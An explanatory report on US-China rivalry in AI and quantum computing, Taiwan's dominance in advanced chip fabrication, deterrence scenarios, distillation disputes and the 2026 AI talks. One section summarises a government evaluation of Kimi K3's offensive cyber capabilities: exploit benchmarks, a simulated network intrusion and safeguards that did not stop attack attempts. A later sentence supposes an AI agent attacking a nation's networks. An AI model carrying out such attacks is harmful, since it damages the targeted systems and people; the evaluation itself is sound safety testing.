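# US-China Competition in AI and Quantum Computing, and the Strategic Weight of Taiwan's Chips

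## Background: advanced chips, Taiwan's status and deterrence

The United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing, which uses the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale to tackle some problems beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Progress in AI depends heavily on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute depends on how many AI chips companies can buy and how good those chips are. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that specialises in the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic inside an AI model. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the best ones. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its own territory.

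Analysts disagree about how the world's need for Taiwanese chips affects the risk of a Chinese attack. Some think it discourages one. Others think it gives Beijing a reason to attack, or doubt that Chinese leaders would weigh chips much in the decision.

### From a design to a server

Nvidia designs Blackwell, a leading AI chip, in California. It is a "fabless" company, meaning it owns no chip factories, or fabs. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software. Three firms based in the United States held 85 per cent of the market for that software, according to BCG and SIA (2021), a joint study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body. The United States therefore holds a chokepoint, a step that one or a few firms control and others cannot easily replace, in chip design.

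Nvidia then sends the design to TSMC, a foundry that manufactures chips designed by other companies. TSMC prints the pattern onto silicon discs called wafers, layer by layer, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Inside an EUV machine, a laser vaporises droplets of molten tin, the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and very precise mirrors project that light onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, so the Netherlands holds this chokepoint, though not quite alone. BCG and SIA counted about 100,000 parts in each machine, from more than 5,000 suppliers, with the mirrors coming from Germany and the light source from an American subsidiary of ASML.

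Taiwan's fabs also depend on materials with supply chokepoints that they do not control. Japanese vendors supply about 90 per cent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. Chinese companies are almost the only suppliers of gallium and germanium, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's helium, had to halt production because of the war in Iran, as the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) notes.

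Taiwan's part in this process is fabrication. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity, according to *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. The nanometre labels name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer describe the size of every feature on the chip. Blackwell belongs to the 5-nanometre family.

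AI processors need very fast access to data, so a finished AI chip also includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its most expensive component. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, along with the American firm Micron, so South Korea holds the chokepoint in memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls HBM perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

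The memory then goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), sets them side by side on a base with dense, short connections, so that data can move between them fast enough. TSMC essentially controls the world's capacity for this step too, which gives Taiwan a second chokepoint. A new fab in another country does not end dependence on Taiwan if its wafers still have to go there for packaging. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, put TSMC's monthly targets at 125,000 CoWoS wafers and 165,000 wafers at 3 nanometres.

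Finally, contract manufacturers mount the chips on trays, build the trays into servers and fit the servers into racks. Most of the large manufacturers are Taiwanese, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron, but not all of their plants are in Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in September that plants in Vietnam concentrate on trays, plants in Mexico on complete servers, and plants in the United States on the last stage, configuring racks close to the cloud companies that buy them. No country has a chokepoint here like the Netherlands' in lithography, but Taiwan's cluster of suppliers is still hard to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners there.

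China has its own, much smaller supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and has them made elsewhere because American export controls cut off its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

### What "90 per cent" counts

Writers often state that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The number seems to come from a table in BCG and SIA, which gave Taiwan 92 per cent and South Korea 8 per cent. The table covered only logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) of generations below 10 nanometres, and it measured installed capacity in 2019 by plant location, not chips produced. The cut-off also mattered, because American plants making 10-nanometre chips, such as Intel's, fell just outside it. They belonged to the 10 to 22 nanometre range, where the same table gave the United States 43 per cent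 of capacity.

Later writers defined the figure more loosely. Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, credits the 92 per cent to the US International Trade Commission in 2023, two years after the table appeared, and describes it as a share of production. Schell, Diamond and Ellis, in *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, attribute more than 90 per cent to TSMC alone, as do Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, and many others. The Stimson Center says that about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan. Taiwan's capacity, Taiwan's output and TSMC's output were nearly the same in 2019, but they have diverged since TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona.

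The consultants and the trade body repeated their count for 2022 in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) and got 69 per cent for Taiwan and 31 per cent for South Korea. New Samsung lines may explain part of the fall in Taiwan's share, but a drop that steep in three years suggests that the data or the method changed too. The paper forecasts 47 per cent for Taiwan and 28 per cent for the United States by 2032.

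Other counts use different measures. TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taipei, measures shares of foundry capacity, which the Taipei Times (2023) and van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* both reported. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts wafers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives TSMC's share of the foundry market, the figure usually quoted in headlines.

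| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry capacity at 7, 5 and 3 nm, 2023 | Taiwan 80%; forecast for 2026, 66% | Taipei Times |
| Capacity at 16/14 nm and below | Taiwan 68%; forecast for 2027, 60% | van Gerven |
| Capacity that uses EUV machines | Taiwan 80% | van Gerven |
| Logic capacity below 20 nm, September 2025, in wafers a month (8-inch equivalents) | Taiwan 1.55 million; United States 0.84 million; China 0.39 million | OECD |
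| Market of foundries that make only other firms' designs, all generations, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5% | Focus Taiwan |
| A wider foundry market that includes companies making their own non-memory chips, forecast for 2026 | TSMC 44% | Zeng |

The last two rows are poor guides to the leading edge, the newest generation in volume production, because they mix old chips with new ones and include TSMC's plants abroad. Taiwan is also not the only producer of the newest generation. Intel and Samsung reached the market with 2-nanometre devices in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's advantage is in volume and in yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer. In the third quarter, 2-nanometre production made up 8 per cent of its wafer revenue, up from 3 per cent a quarter earlier, and all generations from 7 nanometres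 down made up 79 per cent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

For AI chips alone, the concentration is higher than any of these figures. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, primarily in Taiwan, and an annual AI report covered by the Taipei Times (2026) in April reached the same conclusion about the company. The familiar number is therefore too high for advanced logic in general, at least by the later capacity counts, and if anything too low for TSMC's share of leading-edge AI chips. The split between Taiwan and Arizona is less clear. In May, one of TSMC's six planned Arizona fabs was running. This year the company is building 25 fabs and packaging plants worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan.

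The 90 per cent figure for AI servers also has a different meaning. In 2024 Taiwan's economics ministry said that Taiwanese manufacturers accounted for over 90 per cent of world shipments, according to Chuang and Ke's *Taiwan delivers over 90% of global AI server shipments, says MOEA*. The figure is based on the manufacturer's nationality, so it includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico or Texas. Foxconn alone has roughly 40 per cent of the market, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Taiwan's Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute expects 4.6 million AI servers to ship worldwide in 2026, a fifth more than in 2025. Its deputy director-general, Edward Lin, told the Taipei Times that Taiwan would remain the manufacturers' main base for AI servers even as their capacity abroad grows.

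### How Taiwan came to make the world's chips

In 1974 Taiwan's government chose semiconductors as a way to move the economy beyond agriculture. Taiwan had no chip industry to build on, so the state-funded Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a chipmaking process from the American firm RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. In 1980 the government opened a science park at Hsinchu, where, according to BCG and SIA, tax credits could cover up to 35 per cent of a fab's capital costs. In 2021 they estimated that Taiwanese incentives still covered 25 to 30 per cent of the ten-year cost of a new fab, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the United States and Europe.

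Morris Chang became head of the institute in 1985, after a quarter of a century at Texas Instruments, and founded TSMC in 1987. The government put up close to half of the capital and the Dutch electronics firm Philips more than a quarter. At the time, most chip companies manufactured what they designed, and a small design firm had to rent spare capacity from a larger one, which might be a competitor. Chang proposed that TSMC make chips for any company and design none of its own, so that customers could share their designs without fear that it would copy them.

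That split between design and manufacturing suited both sides. American firms could invest in design, where margins were high, and a start-up like Nvidia could enter the market without owning a factory. TSMC collected orders from all of them, which kept its fabs full and gave its engineers more practice than anyone else's. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to Varadarajan and colleagues.

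The cost of each new generation then drove most rivals out. Between 2015 and 2019 the five largest foundries together spent about $75 billion on plant and equipment. TSMC alone spent more than half as much, $40.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. A competitor would need money on that scale, and customers willing to trust it with their designs before it had proved it could make them reliably. Liu cites the difficulty of winning that trust, and know-how that engineers cannot write down, as reasons Taiwan's place in the chain is hard to fill in the short to medium term.

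### Taiwan's legal and political status

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of all China, took it over. In 1949 that government lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to the island. The People's Republic, which the Communists founded in Beijing, has never governed Taiwan, but it regards Taiwan as a province and unification as a task left over from the war. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has called unification a historical task that China will definitely complete. An Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if Beijing concludes that no chance of peaceful unification remains. The third condition is vague enough to let China's leaders decide when it has been met.

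Beijing has long offered Taiwan a peaceful settlement under "one country, two systems", the arrangement it applied to Hong Kong. Schell and colleagues write that few Taiwanese have much confidence in it since the crackdown there, and that an overwhelming majority prefer the status quo. Taiwan elects its own president, has its own army and issues its own passports, but only about a dozen states formally recognise it.

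The United States has had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1979, when it recognised Beijing. It "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, choosing that word to avoid endorsing the position, and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taipei. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, declaring that the United States would regard any effort to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to the peace of the Western Pacific and a matter of grave concern. The Act provides for sales of defensive arms to Taiwan and makes it American policy to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress and the two decide together how to respond, but the Act does not oblige the United States to fight.

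Successive presidents have deliberately left open whether the United States would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. It is meant to restrain both Beijing, which has to plan for American forces arriving, and Taipei, which cannot count on them if it provokes a war by declaring independence. Joe Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, but each time his officials insisted that policy had not changed. Donald Trump declined to answer the question in February 2025. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned him that mishandling "the Taiwan question" could lead to conflict, according to Chinese state media.

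### Deterrence and the forms an attack could take

Deterrence means discouraging a government from attacking, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two forms of it in 1959. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of success. Mobile anti-ship missiles, sea mines and drones on Taiwan, and American submarines nearby, make a landing fleet less likely to reach the beach. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would follow even a successful attack, such as sanctions, lost trade or strikes on the attacker's own territory. Losing access to Taiwanese chips would be a punishment for China, which still imports many of them. Chips can also contribute to denial if American dependence on Taiwan makes American forces more likely to defend it. These two claims need separate evidence.

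Either kind of threat works only if the other side believes it and is assured that restraint will bring a better outcome than attack. A government that expects to lose Taiwan for good if it waits may attack despite a credible threat. Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning that the attacker moves now because it expects to be weaker later, not because the other side is about to strike.

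Beijing's choice of attack would also matter a good deal for the chips. An invasion means carrying an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and occupying the island. It is the hardest option, and the only one that directly puts Chinese soldiers inside the fabs. A blockade cuts off sea and air traffic by force without landing troops. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, and its fabs need foreign gases, chemicals and spare parts, so a blockade could stop production while leaving the buildings intact. Beijing could tighten or lift it as a crisis developed, or start with something milder, such as coast-guard inspections that it described as law enforcement. China's exercises after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022 gave a hint of this approach. They included six live-fire drills and naval and air deployments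 around the island.

Missile strikes could wreck Taiwan's fabs, or the power stations that supply them, within hours. Repairs would be slow because replacement machines would have to come from ASML and other suppliers. Strikes could therefore deny the fabs to the United States, but they would not give Beijing control of the island. To gain the fabs for itself, Beijing would need an invasion, or a blockade that ended in surrender with the fabs still standing.

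Five views on what the chips mean for war and peace dominate the debate:

1. Chip dependence protects Taiwan, because an attack would cut off supplies that China and the rest of the world need and would give the United States a strong reason to intervene; this is the "silicon shield".
2. The factories are a prize, and the prospect of capturing them makes an attack more attractive to Beijing.
3. China might blockade or destroy the factories without hoping to use them, in order to slow American AI before the United States gains a lasting advantage.
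4. Beijing's decision will turn on politics and on its military odds, with chips at most a minor consideration.
5. Whatever the chips are worth, they are no reason for the United States to fight China.

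## How analysts describe the AI race and who they say is ahead

People use "the AI race" for at least five contests: building the most capable model, having the most compute, spreading AI through the economy, using it in war, and reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The United States leads in models and compute. Which country leads in adoption depends on the measure, outsiders know too little about military AI to rank the two, and there is no agreed test for when AGI has been reached. The distinction matters for Taiwan because a race for compute depends on TSMC's factories far more directly than a race to put AI into hospitals and car plants does.

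### Who leads in what

In November 2026 the most capable public model was American. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

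The gap in compute is much wider. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's December article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That figure presumably includes chips that American firms design and TSMC fabricates, mostly in Taiwan.

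The two ratios are compatible because Chinese companies get much of their compute from American chips. They buy some legally, smuggle others and, above all, rent time on chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. American companies also plan to spend far more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI firms, planned a little over $53 billion across three years.

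Chinese policy puts more weight on adoption. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the government's "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), China leads in installing industrial robots. Its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have often topped the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American firms still have far more customers. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many every week. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

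Secrecy makes military AI hard to compare. At least seven Chinese university labs that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found that researchers with ties to the army and the defence industry had published work on copying the abilities of leading models. Both findings are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it can do.

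No test shows which country is closer to AGI, so forecasters look at inputs such as compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute was arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress, which would put the United States well ahead. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told the magazine that the United States leads on most metrics, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

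### How analysts measure the gap between models

Epoch AI found that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then measures how long Chinese labs took to reach a score that an American model already had. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Alibaba was at least five months behind on this measure.

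This method counts from a model's public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The method also measures how long ago an American lab had a model as good as today's best Chinese one, but Chinese labs could need more or less time than that to match today's best American model, depending on how fast each side progresses.

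Preference rankings are based on people's votes rather than tests. On the website Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Heffernan. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found an American lead of 2.7 per cent and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed".

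The percentage means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any prediction about who wins. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That edge is small, but many people ask questions that either model can answer well, and they may then vote on tone or layout. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user would notice, but a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or a long research project.

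In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared leading open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. It estimated that the open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The comparison covered cybersecurity (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*), so it does not measure AI capabilities in general.

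| Method | Finding | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks, in months | China behind by seven on average (four to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Index of many benchmarks, in points | United States 65, China 47 | November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Votes between pairs of answers | United States 1,503, China 1,464 | March 2026 | Heffernan |
| Government cyber tests of open models, in months | Open models behind by four to seven | July 2026 | NDTV |

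Artificial Analysis also changed its method during the autumn. It added tests, including one of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did somewhat worse. Part of the 18-point gap may therefore come from the new method. The rest seems to reflect a run of strong American releases.

### Kimi K3 and the US-UK assessment

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and called it the world's largest open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It contains 896 specialised sub-networks and sends each request through only 16 of them, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

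Moonshot said K3 came first or second on most of six coding benchmarks. It was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, and it entered Artificial Analysis's index in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that K3 had fallen to ninth two months later because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

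A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. But K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine, in any of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models did so in 20 on average, according to the study.

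The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for completing the attack.

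Both agencies called these results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 could therefore be less capable than the American models and still be more useful to some attackers.

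Assessments of K3's general ability also put it some way behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it trailed by about six months, and by at least four, partly because Moonshot had run its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically takes far more computation than rivals use in similar tests. An unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it is a strong model that arrived roughly on schedule, a less dramatic result than some July headlines suggested.

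### Distillation and the Institute for Progress estimate

If American labs have 16 times the compute, one would expect their lead to be longer than about seven months. Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A lab sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and, where it can, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

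Copying a model takes much less compute than training the original. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A lab that distils the resulting model gets worked solutions without having to run the failed attempts.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimated that the 16-fold compute ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It then estimated, from evidence that includes DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that copying American models shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured.

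80,000 Hours describes the effect as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures fit together if every doubling of the compute ratio is worth the same amount of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

A ratio of 16 is four doublings, which gives 13 months. If China had four times as many chips, the ratio would fall to four, or two doublings, which gives 6.5 months.

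The estimate assumes, among other things, that this conversion rate is right and will stay the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas the rule above gives just under 11 months. A longer natural lead would mean that Chinese labs gain more from copying, or from something else, than the institute thinks.

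Another assumption is that the compute available to labs approximates the compute they use to improve models. Heffernan calls the 16-fold figure a ratio of training compute, while ChinaTalk describes it as a ratio of all the AI compute available to the top labs. American labs have many more customers to serve, so the ratio for research and training alone could be smaller.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs use each chip about as well as American ones. ChinaTalk defends this by citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that there is no obvious reason why labs with little compute would discover better methods faster than labs with plenty, which can run more experiments. Chinese labs have made important efficiency gains, but American labs can adopt those too.

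The figure for distillation is the least certain part. A small model learning mathematics from its own developer's larger model is very different from a frontier model learning many skills from a rival's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as large for some skills, particularly where a lab has no training method of its own, and modest for others. ChinaTalk suspects that 6.5 months understates China's total gain from following, since Chinese labs can also buy training data more cheaply a few months late, read about methods that work, or steal them. Adding that gain to ChinaTalk's guess that the true gap is about nine months would put China more than 15 months behind without this help, although the article's summary gives 13 to 14.

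The institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends extending the American lead to gain time to manage the risks of AI. Saif Khan, a co-author, is also the source of the Hindustan Times' estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, so that estimate is not independent confirmation.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. The US government named about six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, and described the copying as "industrial scale". China's government called the accusations unfounded. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's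 Fable to build K3, according to Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*.

Most of the public numbers on distillation come from Anthropic, which sells the models in question and wants tighter controls on China. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The volume suggests that Chinese companies found the outputs worth collecting, but it does not show how much their models improved. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as political and argue that Washington has used distillation to unite Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda.

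Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House. Another, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it difficult to overtake.

American labs have since tried to block the practice. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. If the Institute for Progress is right, the gap should now widen towards a year. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might already be growing to nine months. But Washington was also restricting chip rentals in Asia at the time, so a wider gap could be due to either measure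 or both.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Donald Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his administration's AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*. The best argument that AI is literally a race is that AI is starting to do AI research. A lab with better models could then improve its next models faster, so a lead of a few months would grow instead of shrinking. Anthropic argues that this acceleration has begun, and that Washington could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its export controls and stopping distillation. Those measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

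The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of compute, but its conclusion depends on timing. In its scenario, AI begins to speed up its own development around 2027 or 2028, too soon for China to catch up in chips. The group's *Why America Wins* concedes that China would be in a strong position if this did not happen until the 2030s. Much of the disagreement about the race is over when this speedup will begin.

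Other analysts think China is running a different race. JPMorganChase describes an American bet on the most capable models and a Chinese bet on wide adoption, cheap "good enough" models and exports of Chinese technology. *Two Loops* (2026), by staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explains how the Chinese bet could succeed. Factories that use AI generate data, the data improve the models, and better models lead to more use. American export controls mostly target the chips for training frontier models and do little to interrupt this cycle.

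Astral Codex Ten goes further and argues that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not accept lagging by a year or two. That inference is shaky, since a government that cannot get enough advanced chips has good reason to emphasise adoption whatever it believes about AGI. Some Chinese companies also do not share the state's priorities. According to AI Under Heaven, the launch of ChatGPT persuaded DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that AGI was a good bet. Chinese leaders' beliefs matter for Taiwan because they would have more to fear from waiting if they expected the winner of the AI race to gain a decisive advantage than if they mainly wanted AI in China's factories.

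Critics of the race framing ask who benefits from it. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that executives and officials invoke China to justify data centres and lax regulation that most Americans dislike. 80,000 Hours notes that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said "every month counts" against China yet pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says China is "nanoseconds" behind, and he wants to sell it more chips. These interests are a good reason to check the claims about the race, but they are not evidence of whether a long lead would be decisive.

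Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues instead that American officials never specify how large a lead would be enough. Each time the benchmarks show China behind, officials turn to another supposed Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data. Qian answers each of these. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace missing chips. Chinese labs train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data as everyone else.

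The evidence on distillation also weakens the view that the two countries advance independently. If Chinese labs advance partly by following American ones, slower American progress would slow them too. ChinaTalk concludes that American labs could slow down considerably without losing the lead, though they would lose part of it if they accepted limits on compute. This argument holds only while China still depends on copying and on American chips.

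### The AI talks of 2026

The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk. According to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Until then, cooperation had gone little further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

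The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, the two sides then agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Such a channel could help if, for instance, an AI agent attacked one country's networks and its government suspected the other of ordering the attack.

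The summit also led to an exchange about what to call AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, without confirming his account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Relations over AI remained poor. In October the Chinese authorities dismissed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for more caution and regulation as "fearmongering", and Trump called the warnings of existential risk "a hoax". To limit AI development, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an unsafe system, which would take significant trust-building, according to the Straits Times article.

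## The quantum computing race and whether it depends on Taiwan

Governments often say they must lead in quantum technology as well as AI. Quantum technology covers three fields with different front-runners. Quantum computers would solve certain problems, including the mathematical problems that protect encrypted messages, far faster than any ordinary computer. Quantum communication sends encryption keys as single particles of light, which an eavesdropper cannot measure without disturbing them. Quantum sensors measure time, gravity and magnetic fields, ideally well enough to guide a submarine or an aircraft without satellite signals.

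China has built more quantum communication infrastructure than any other country. It launched Micius, a satellite for distributing quantum keys, in 2016, and runs a fibre link of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai. The United States has built less, partly because its National Security Agency (NSA) advises against relying on such links for secret traffic and prefers new mathematical ciphers that work on existing networks. Quantum sensing is harder to compare because armed forces keep their best results secret. Most of the strategic argument is about quantum computing.

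### Qubits, errors and the threshold

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of the two until it is measured. The state of a group of qubits can't always be described by listing the state of each one. Quantum algorithms make the paths to wrong answers cancel out, so that a measurement probably gives the right one. This works only for problems with a suitable structure, such as finding the factors of a large number.

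Heat, vibration and stray signals disturb qubits, causing errors. In 2024 the best large chips made a mistake in about one of every thousand operations on a pair of qubits, but many useful algorithms need an error rate below one in ten billion (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, 2024).

Error correction is meant to close that gap by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, the usual scheme for superconducting chips, the physical qubits sit on a grid. About half of them, the data qubits, hold the information. The rest repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits still agree, without revealing the information. A program on an ordinary computer, the decoder, then uses the failed checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

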